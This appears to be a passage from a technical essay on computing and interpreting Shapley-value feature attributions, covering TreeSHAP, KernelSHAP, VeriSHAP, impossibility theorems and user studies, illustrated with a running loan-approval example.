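Chen and colleagues explain that the "interventional" version of TreeSHAP, the SHAP package's method for tree models, gives exact baseline or marginal attributions in time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of reference records. For an ensemble, it adds up the results for the separate trees.

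The path-dependent version is faster because it doesn't go through reference records, but its output is harder to describe. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that took each one. Chen and colleagues describe this output as a biased estimate of the conditional attributions.

The loan model shows how large the bias can be. Take the population in which half the applicants have both a job and savings and the other half have neither, where the marginal attributions are 10 and 5 and the conditional ones 7.5 and 7.5. For the tree that asks about the job first, v(none) = 15, v(job) = 30 and v(savings) = 15, so the path-dependent method gives the job 15 points and savings none. Now rewrite the tree so that it asks about savings first and then about the job in both branches. Every applicant, real or imaginary,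 still gets the same score, but v(job) is now 20 and v(savings) is 30, and the attributions change to 2.5 and 12.5. (These are the causal values we found earlier for jobs that produce savings and for savings that lead to jobs. The order of the tree's questions has taken the place of a causal order.)

Van den Broeck and colleagues give their own counterexample and prove that no repair can make the algorithm compute exact conditional attributions in polynomial time, unless every #P problem can also be solved in polynomial time. Because the algorithm gives the same numbers on every run, an analyst may assume they are exact.

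### Sampling, regression and learned estimates

For models without such structure, analysts estimate the Shapley value. The simplest way is to average the contributions over randomly drawn orders. Our applicant's job adds 10 points in one order and 15 in the other, so a single draw is off by 2.5 points. The typical error of an average over m draws is 2.5/√m, which is 0.25 points for 100 draws. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

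This rate depends on how much a feature's contributions vary, not on the number of coalitions. One order of the 196 image patches requires 197 values of v, so a thousand orders require fewer than 200,000. Sampling therefore makes an otherwise impossible calculation practical, as long as a small error is acceptable.

Following every sampled order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. If the model has no joint effects among three or more features, this removes the error completely, because an order and its reverse give a pair's dividend once to each feature, which averages to equal shares. Chen and colleagues report that in practice this does nearly as well as much more elaborate sampling schemes.

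KernelSHAP, from the 2017 SHAP paper, replaces the average with the same regression as Faith-Shap, but assigns numbers only to single features. For our applicant, the two numbers must add up to 20 and be as close as possible to what each feature adds alone, which is 10 for the job and 5 for savings. The closest fit raises both by 2.5, to 12.5 and 7.5. With many features, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of coalitions.

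Chen and colleagues compared the main estimators on boosted tree models, for which interventional TreeSHAP gave the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP, with each sampled coalition paired with its complement, had the lowest error on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that sample separately for each feature did better. These adaptive methods can stop sampling early for features whose contributions hardly vary and take more samples for the others. To test this explanation, they added 100 useless features to the 10-feature dataset. All the estimators became less accurate, but the adaptive ones lost the least accuracy.

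FastSHAP trains a neural network in advance to output attributions directly, using KernelSHAP's regression as the training objective. Each explanation then takes a single pass through that network, which suits a developer who must explain millions of predictions. However, drawing more samples for one applicant can't correct an error the network has learned, and retraining it gives somewhat different attributions.

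### Provable bounds for neural networks

A #P-hardness result concerns the worst case, and exact Shapley values may be easier to compute for the models people train. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, make this point about NP-hard problems in general. They cite solvers for one important class of these problems, which have become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s through better algorithms and hardware.

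Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, apply similar methods to Shapley values. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, uses a technique for proving that no small change to an image can alter a network's answer. Given a range of possible inputs, the technique works through the network layer by layer to find a range that must contain the output. VeriSHAP uses this to bound a feature's contributions to a group of coalitions at once. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the group into coalitions with and without some other feature, and bounds each half.

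For our applicant, the job adds between 10 and 15 points to any coalition, so its attribution must lie between 10 and 15. If we split the coalitions by whether they contain savings, the job's contribution is 15 throughout one half and 10 throughout the other. Each half has half the Shapley weight, so the attribution is 12.5. With more features, we often don't need to split every group down to single coalitions, because the contribution is constant or nearly constant across many of them. If the model is linear, the first bounds are already exact.

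Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on small networks for tabular data, using the marginal value function with 100 reference records. In the table, "within 10%" means the algorithm determined every attribution to within 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Trying every coalition | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
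| Mushrooms | 22 | Out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Cars | 25 | Out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Out of memory | 49 s | Not within 600 s |
| Sonar | 60 | Out of memory | 13 s | Not within 600 s |

The 13-second sonar result is limited by the width of its bounds. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would get under 2% of it, so bounds of plus or minus 10% could leave the signs of most attributions undetermined. In a separate run on one sonar record, the bounds narrowed to about 1.1% within 400 seconds. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, VeriSHAP found no tight bounds.

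These networks had one to three hidden layers of 4 to 64 neurons each. On the mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues tested a single hidden layer of up to 32,768 neurons, and the run time grew only in proportion to the network, so size alone was not the obstacle. The shape of the function matters more. For mushroom networks with eight hidden neurons, computing the exact values took 25 seconds when the network was made of straight-line pieces and 670 seconds when it used a smooth curve called tanh.

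They also explained a small image classifier's output for a handwritten digit, dividing the image into 64 squares. VeriSHAP found the exact attributions in 34 seconds, despite there being more than $10^{19}$ coalitions, because v was constant across many of them. The baseline was an all-black image, and digits in this dataset have a black background, so adding many of the squares to a coalition probably changed nothing. A photograph with the average image as its baseline would be a harder test.

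VeriSHAP also gives researchers exact values for checking estimators on larger problems. In these checks, LeverageSHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP that samples coalitions by a different rule, was more accurate than the original. The accuracy of TreeMSR, a newer estimator, varied considerably between datasets, which earlier tests of it on tree models had not shown.

Boetius and colleagues add that an estimate comes with no indication of its error, so they ran each estimator 100 times. For KernelSHAP with the largest samples that fit in memory, this took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, compared with 25 seconds for VeriSHAP. Repeating the runs makes estimation look slower than it has to be, since a single KernelSHAP run took about 3.5 seconds, and an analyst who samples orders can gauge the error from the spread of the contributions within one run. But neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR matched VeriSHAP's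 accuracy with the memory available.

### Is cost a conceptual objection?

A well-defined quantity can still take a long time to compute. If computation time were the only problem with the exact Shapley value, critics would have reason to ask for faster computers, but not for a different concept.

The objection has more force because people choose the Shapley value over simpler scores for the axioms it satisfies, and those axioms hold for the exact value. An estimate given to an applicant may not satisfy them.

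Some estimators preserve efficiency. When all features share the same sampled orders, the contributions in each order add up to the total, so their averages do too. KernelSHAP constrains its regression to give the correct total. Methods that sample separately for each feature can miss the total, and they are usually corrected by spreading the difference evenly over all features. Chen and colleagues note that this never takes the estimates further from the true values overall. Suppose, though, that the estimates are 12 for the job, 7 for savings and 0 for a third feature that the model ignores, and the total should be 20. Spreading the missing 1 evenly gives the ignored feature 1/3, so the correction restores efficiency but violates the dummy axiom.

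Sampling also breaks symmetry. Suppose again that the bank lends to anyone with at least 25 points and that we explain the approval. The job and savings then play identical roles, so each has an exact Shapley value of 3/8. In any one order, whichever joins first adds 1/4 and the other adds 1/2. An analyst who samples 101 orders can't get a tie, and a second run may reverse which of the two comes out ahead. If the bank reports only the main reason for a decision, the reason it gives will therefore depend on which orders were sampled.

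For unbiased estimators, these failures are small and shrink as the sample grows. They are a reason to report features with close estimates as tied, but they hardly count against the Shapley value itself, because they come from sampling error.

More computation doesn't correct a wrong value function. If a surrogate has learned the conditional averages badly, or masked patches make an image classifier behave strangely, a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the exact Shapley value of the wrong game. Similarly, VeriSHAP guarantees its bounds for whatever v the analyst supplies, even a wrong one, and Boetius and colleagues say they don't mean to defend SHAP's axiomatic foundations.

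### Estimates with intervals

A defender can reply that nobody needs the exact value if the estimate is unbiased and comes with an interval. With 400 sampled orders, the bank could report 12.5 points for the job, plus or minus 0.25. That is precise enough for any applicant's purposes, and the error is much smaller than the effect of changing the baseline, which moved the same attribution between 0 and 30.

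The interval has to cover all the sampling, however. Against the four kinds of reference applicant, the job's attribution was 20, 30, 0 and 0. If the bank estimates the marginal value function from 100 randomly chosen applicants, this spread alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the honest interval is closer to plus or minus 2.5. Sampling more orders won't narrow it. (If the bank really means to compare her with those 100 people and no one else, there is no such error.)

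An analyst may also want to describe the world rather than one fitted model, for example how much a job contributes to people's actual chances of repaying a loan. Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for this case. They define the attributions using the true average outcome for people with given features, which the analyst has to estimate from data. They study the mean absolute or mean squared attribution over the population, which most feature rankings are based on.

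Whitehouse and colleagues show that averaging a trained model's attributions generally doesn't give valid confidence intervals, because the model's errors carry over into the average and shrink too slowly as the data grow. They add correction terms that cancel the leading part of these errors. For the mean absolute attribution, they also replace the absolute value, which has a corner at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows. The resulting estimates are approximately normal in large samples, which makes ordinary confidence intervals possible.

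These intervals partly support the defender's reply, but they don't apply to our applicant's 12.5, which concerns one person and the bank's own model. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a method for estimating the attribution at a single point, but its estimates improve more slowly as data is added, and it assumes that attributions vary smoothly from person to person.

Their own method also assumes that any mixture of two people's features could belong to a real person. This is false when job and savings always go together. The calculation would then include the repayment rate of people with a job and no savings, even though the bank would never find such a person, however many records it collected.

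## What can be concluded about the model from an attribution

The person who receives an attribution from the bank will probably use it to predict how the model behaves. Even an attribution computed exactly, with no sampling error, can mislead her. Raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and a feature with an attribution of zero may still matter.

Kumar and colleagues show this for the first assumption with a model that has a single feature:

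$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2.$$

The feature x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the model's average output 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so her attribution is 2. The model can't give a score higher than 2, and any change in x would lower her score, though she might take the attribution as a reason to raise x further.

This example has only one feature, so there are no correlations or interactions, and no feature orderings to average over. The attribution is just the output minus the average output. It compares her with the population, but she wants to compare her value of x with slightly higher and lower ones.

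The same thing happens with a straight line. Suppose a model gives one point for each year an applicant has spent in her present job, and half the reference applicants have spent 2 years and half 8, for an average of 5. An applicant with 2 years gets an attribution of −3, one with 5 years gets 0, and one with 8 years gets 3, yet another year would add one point for each of them. The sign shows which side of the average an applicant is on, and the zero shows only that her years in the job are average. An applicant who knows the average can recover the slope by dividing her attribution by her difference from the average, which for the applicant with 2 years is −3/−3 = 1. This works only if the model is a straight line and she isn't exactly average.

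Choosing a more useful comparison doesn't solve the problem when there are several features. Suppose a loan applicant with neither a job nor savings scores 0 and is compared with someone who has both and scores 30. Her attributions are −20 for the job and −10 for savings. But getting only a job would raise her score by 10 points, and getting only savings wouldn't raise it at all. She can't read an attribution as the gain from changing one feature, because it averages the effect of making that change first and the effect of making it second.

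### The reader as a tester of hypotheses

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a wide range of models no rule for interpreting attributions can be reliable.

They treat the reader as someone testing a hypothesis. She wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases within a small range around its present value. She knows the record and the reference population, but she can't run the model. She starts from the hypothesis that the output rises and uses the attributions to decide whether to reject it in favour of the hypothesis that the output falls. She can use any decision rule, including one that involves tossing a coin.

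Two numbers measure how good her rule is. Its specificity is the probability that she keeps the hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models she considers possible. If she ignores the attributions and tosses a coin, both equal 1/2. If she always keeps the hypothesis, the specificity is 1 and the sensitivity is 0. The two numbers add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the attributions. The theorem states that rules that use the attributions can't do better:

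$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

This holds for every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is efficiency, with the average output as the reference. Linearity is narrower here than in earlier sections: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must get the same attribution as it would from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the marginal value function meet both conditions. Shapley values with the conditional value function aren't linear in this sense, because they spread credit across correlated features even when the model is a sum. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for them but haven't proved one.

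The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values, and some reference cases lie outside the small range the reader is asking about. If the reference cases are the training data, one record outside that range is enough. Second, the models the reader considers possible include ones that behave in any given way inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks made of straight-line pieces can do this unless they are very small.

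### Two models with the same attribution

The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways. The applicant with 5 years in her job might ask about the range from 4 to 6 years. Half the reference applicants still have 2 years and half have 8. Both models below follow straight lines between the values shown.

| Years in the job | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
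| Score from model A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Score from model B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The reference applicants average 3 points under either model, so our applicant's attribution is 5 − 3 = 2 in both cases. But another year in the job would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B.

Suppose she rejects the hypothesis of a rising score with probability p when she sees an attribution of 2. She is then right with probability 1 − p if the model is A, and with probability p if it is B. Her worst-case specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and her worst-case sensitivity at most p, so the two add up to at most 1.

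The general proof likewise fixes the model's behaviour inside the range, then adjusts a slope outside it until the average output gives the desired attribution, which can be any value. If model A gave 88 points instead of 4 to someone with 8 years, the average would be 45 and our applicant's attribution would be −40, although the model would be unchanged between 4 and 6 years. With several features, the proof uses a sum of single-feature functions, and by linearity each feature can be handled separately. Because such sums contain no interactions, also reporting an interaction index would not help the reader tell the models apart.

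The same argument applies when she wants to know whether a feature matters at all. A model that gives 5 points to everyone with up to 6 years in the job and 1 point to those with 8 also gives her an attribution of 2, although small changes in her years would not change her score. The model that gives one point per year gives her an attribution of 0, although each additional year would raise her score.

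Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule for cancer trials had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem requires a feature with a range of values, so it doesn't strictly cover rules that a trial either applies or doesn't. The inference is still unsafe because a feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they did for gender in the admissions example.

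### How often the sign misleads

A worst-case theorem does not rule out that such models are rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study a simple class, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where n is at least 2 and they draw a from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at x = 1, using reference data in which the average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1. The sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of the models.

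For example, let n = 2 and a = 1, so that the model is x² − x, and let the reference data have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. At x = 1 the output is 0 and increasing, but the average output is 0.75, so the attribution is −0.75. With these reference data, the attribution at x = 1 is negative even though the output is increasing for every a between 0.5 and 4, or about 31% of the models.

The proof assumes that the reference data average zero, although the proposition doesn't list this as a condition. Without this assumption, the sign can be wrong much less often. If the only reference case is x = 0.8, the average of x² is 0.64, which meets the stated condition, but the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the models. An attribution computed against a nearby reference case is close to a local comparison, so it is a better guide to local behaviour.

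### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks might also cause fewer problems than the constructed examples. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks, each from a different random seed, on each of five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). They then explained each network's predictions for 20 test records.

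For each record and feature, they made 20 copies, changing only that feature by up to 10% of its full range in either direction. They used the network's outputs on these copies to determine the correct answers to two questions. The first was whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, which matters for recourse, or finding out how someone could get a better outcome. The second was whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparable tests on other records, which matters for detecting spurious features that a model ought to ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The reader's rule was to answer yes to the first question if the attribution exceeded a threshold, and yes to the second if its absolute value did. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted sensitivity against specificity.

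SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the record sometimes did much better: the gradient (the slope of the output at the record), SmoothGrad (the average of gradients over nearby points) and LIME (a linear model fitted to nearby points). On the images, all the methods were close to guessing.

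Part of SHAP's difficulty with the recourse test has little to do with neural networks. In a linear model, applicants above and below the average get attributions of opposite signs for the same slope. If values are spread evenly around the average, the sign matches the slope only half the time, so SHAP would fail the test even on a linear model. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when each feature's baseline was its minimum instead of its average. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign then always matches the slope. The experiment is still evidence against the way people read attributions, because Bilodeau and colleagues took their rule from published uses of SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

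The tests also suited the local methods, because the correct answers depended only on small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a feature matters if the change is small enough, but it can fail for larger changes. The local methods did no better than guessing on images, so replacing SHAP with one of them isn't a general solution.

### What still follows from an attribution

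The theorem concerns readers who know almost nothing about the model. A bank, by contrast, may have trained its model so that the score never falls as income rises. It then knows the direction of income's effect without any attribution.

Attributions are more informative about other questions. Under the marginal value function, an attribution of 2 in the quadratic model means that replacing x with a randomly chosen person's value would lower the output by 2 on average. This is why SHAP did well in the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues.

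A nonzero attribution can be evidence that a model uses a feature. If an exact calculation with the baseline or marginal value function gives an applicant's gender a nonzero attribution, the model must use gender for some inputs, though these may be combinations of feature values that no real applicant has. The conditional value function doesn't allow this inference, because it can give nonzero attributions to features the model doesn't use. With any of the three value functions, a feature can have an attribution of zero even though the model uses it.

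### Features that settle the prediction

Another group of critics uses logic to define when a feature matters. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) searched yes/no functions of three and four features for conflicts between relevance and Shapley values. One function returns the second feature if the first is 1 and the third feature if the first is 0. When all three are 1, the first and second together guarantee the output, and so do the second and third. All three are therefore relevant, but the first gets an attribution of zero. An irrelevant feature can also outrank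 a relevant one. In the two-feature model that Létoffé and colleagues describe, the feature that determined the prediction got 0 and the other got 0.25.

In a second paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such conflicts exist for functions with any number of features above two or three. The conflicts therefore aren't limited to tiny functions, but the proof doesn't establish how often they occur in trained models.

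One of the functions in that paper can be restated as a lending rule. A bank approves anyone who has a job and also has either savings or a guarantor. Each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, so 3/8 of applicants get a loan. An applicant with a guarantor but no job or savings is rejected. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, her attributions are −0.42 for the missing job, −0.04 for the missing savings and 0.08 for the guarantor. The missing job is enough to guarantee her rejection, so the other two features are irrelevant, but their attributions aren't zero.

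A defender of the Shapley value can reply that it measures a different notion of importance. Having a guarantor raises an applicant's chances if the bank knows nothing else about her, so a small positive number seems reasonable, even though a guarantor can't help someone without a job. The dummy axiom doesn't require a zero, because the guarantor changes the value of some coalitions. The reply seems right to me as a matter of definition, but it doesn't help a reader who takes the numbers as a list of what decided her case.

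Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score that sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. The rejected applicant's missing job now gets 1 and the other two features get 0. In general, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

The corrected score still doesn't show how features combine. Suppose again that the bank lends to anyone with at least 25 points under the original loan model. An applicant with a job and savings is approved. Only the two features together guarantee approval, so each gets a score of 1/2. An applicant with neither is rejected. Lacking a job is enough to guarantee rejection, and so is lacking savings, but each feature again gets 1/2. A list of the minimal sufficient sets would distinguish the two cases.

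Létoffé and colleagues compared feature rankings from their tool, nuSHAP, with those from SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that gives most weight to the top few features. They report "essentially no correlation", but the average overlap, where 1 means identical rankings, ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for the iris flower dataset. Low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things, as their definitions already imply, but not which score is more useful to a reader.

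### What people do with attributions

Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what the SHAP software shows but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and others, which found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell whether predictions were correct.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they treat absent features. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, including real financial transactions. For each case, participants decided whether there was a risk and rated their confidence. The screen layout stayed the same across versions, and some cases came without an explanation.

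None of the eight versions made participants more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. They also found that common technical measures of explanation quality, such as how few features share most of the credit, poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations.

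This study tested whether attributions help people judge cases, not whether people understand the model. An analyst could interpret an attribution perfectly and still not know whether the model's score was right, because the attribution divides the score among the features whether or not the score is correct. But many organisations give analysts explanations to improve their decisions, and the result is discouraging for that purpose.

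### Choosing a method for the question

Kumar and colleagues and Bilodeau and colleagues both recommend starting from a specific question. For the loan model, with approval at 25 points, different questions call for different methods:

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would our applicant score if she lost her job? | Run the model on the changed record | 0 instead of 30 |
| What would get a loan for someone with a job but no savings? | Counterfactual explanation | Savings |
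| Which of our applicant's features guarantee her approval? | Minimal sufficient set | The job and savings together |
| How should we divide the 20 points between our applicant and the average? | Shapley value | 12.5 for the job, 7.5 for savings |

The most direct way to find out whether a feature affects the output is to run the model again. For a feature with a range of values, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest trying values at random and checking whether the output changes. If the feature has no effect, the output won't change, so the test gives no false positives. If it has an effect, and the output can't change faster than some known rate, the effect must show up over a whole stretch of values. Twenty random queries would miss a stretch covering a fifth of the range only about 1% of the time.

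The number of queries needed rises steeply when features have to change together. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Detecting such an effect over 90% of the time takes about 20,000 queries. A bank or a hospital may be able to run that many, but the person affected usually can't run the model at all.

Counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and others proposed in 2017, are found by searching for a similar record with the outcome the person wants. Ustun and others later restricted the search to features that people can change. An applicant with neither a job nor savings would find out that she needs both, which she couldn't have learned from attributions of −20 and −10. Several changes may be possible, however, and someone has to decide which would be easiest for her. The method also predicts only the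 model's response to a new record. It doesn't take into account that getting a job may change her other circumstances.

The guarantee that a minimal sufficient set provides depends on which records count as possible. If job and savings always go together, every applicant with a job gets a loan, so the job alone is sufficient among real applicants. It is no longer sufficient if we include an imaginary applicant with a job and no savings, who scores only 10. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check sufficiency only against a sample of records, so the guarantee may not hold for records outside the sample.

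### When the task is to divide a total

Some tasks do require a division. For example, an analyst may want to divide the R² of a linear regression among correlated predictors. Suppose job and savings each explain 50% of the variation in repayments when used alone and 60% when used together. Each raises R² by 50 points if it is added first and by 10 if it is added second, so each gets the average, 30. The value function is easier to justify here than for a single prediction, because the analyst can fit a regression without a given predictor. Kumar and colleagues cite a similar use from 2017, in which Owen and Prieur divided the variance of a function's output among its inputs.

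Some tasks require dividing the difference between two predictions among the inputs. Suppose a bank's forecast of loan losses rises from 100 to 130 million dollars in a quarter, after unemployment and interest rates both rise. The bank has to publish an itemised account whose entries add up to 30 million. The baseline is clear, because the account compares this quarter's inputs with last quarter's. If the rise in unemployment alone would have added 10 million and the rise in interest rates alone 5 million, the Shapley values are 17.5 million for unemployment and 12.5 million for interest rates. These are reasonable entries for the account, as long as nobody uses them to predict the effect of changing one input. If interest rates alone returned to last quarter's level, the forecast would fall by 20 million, not 12.5 million.
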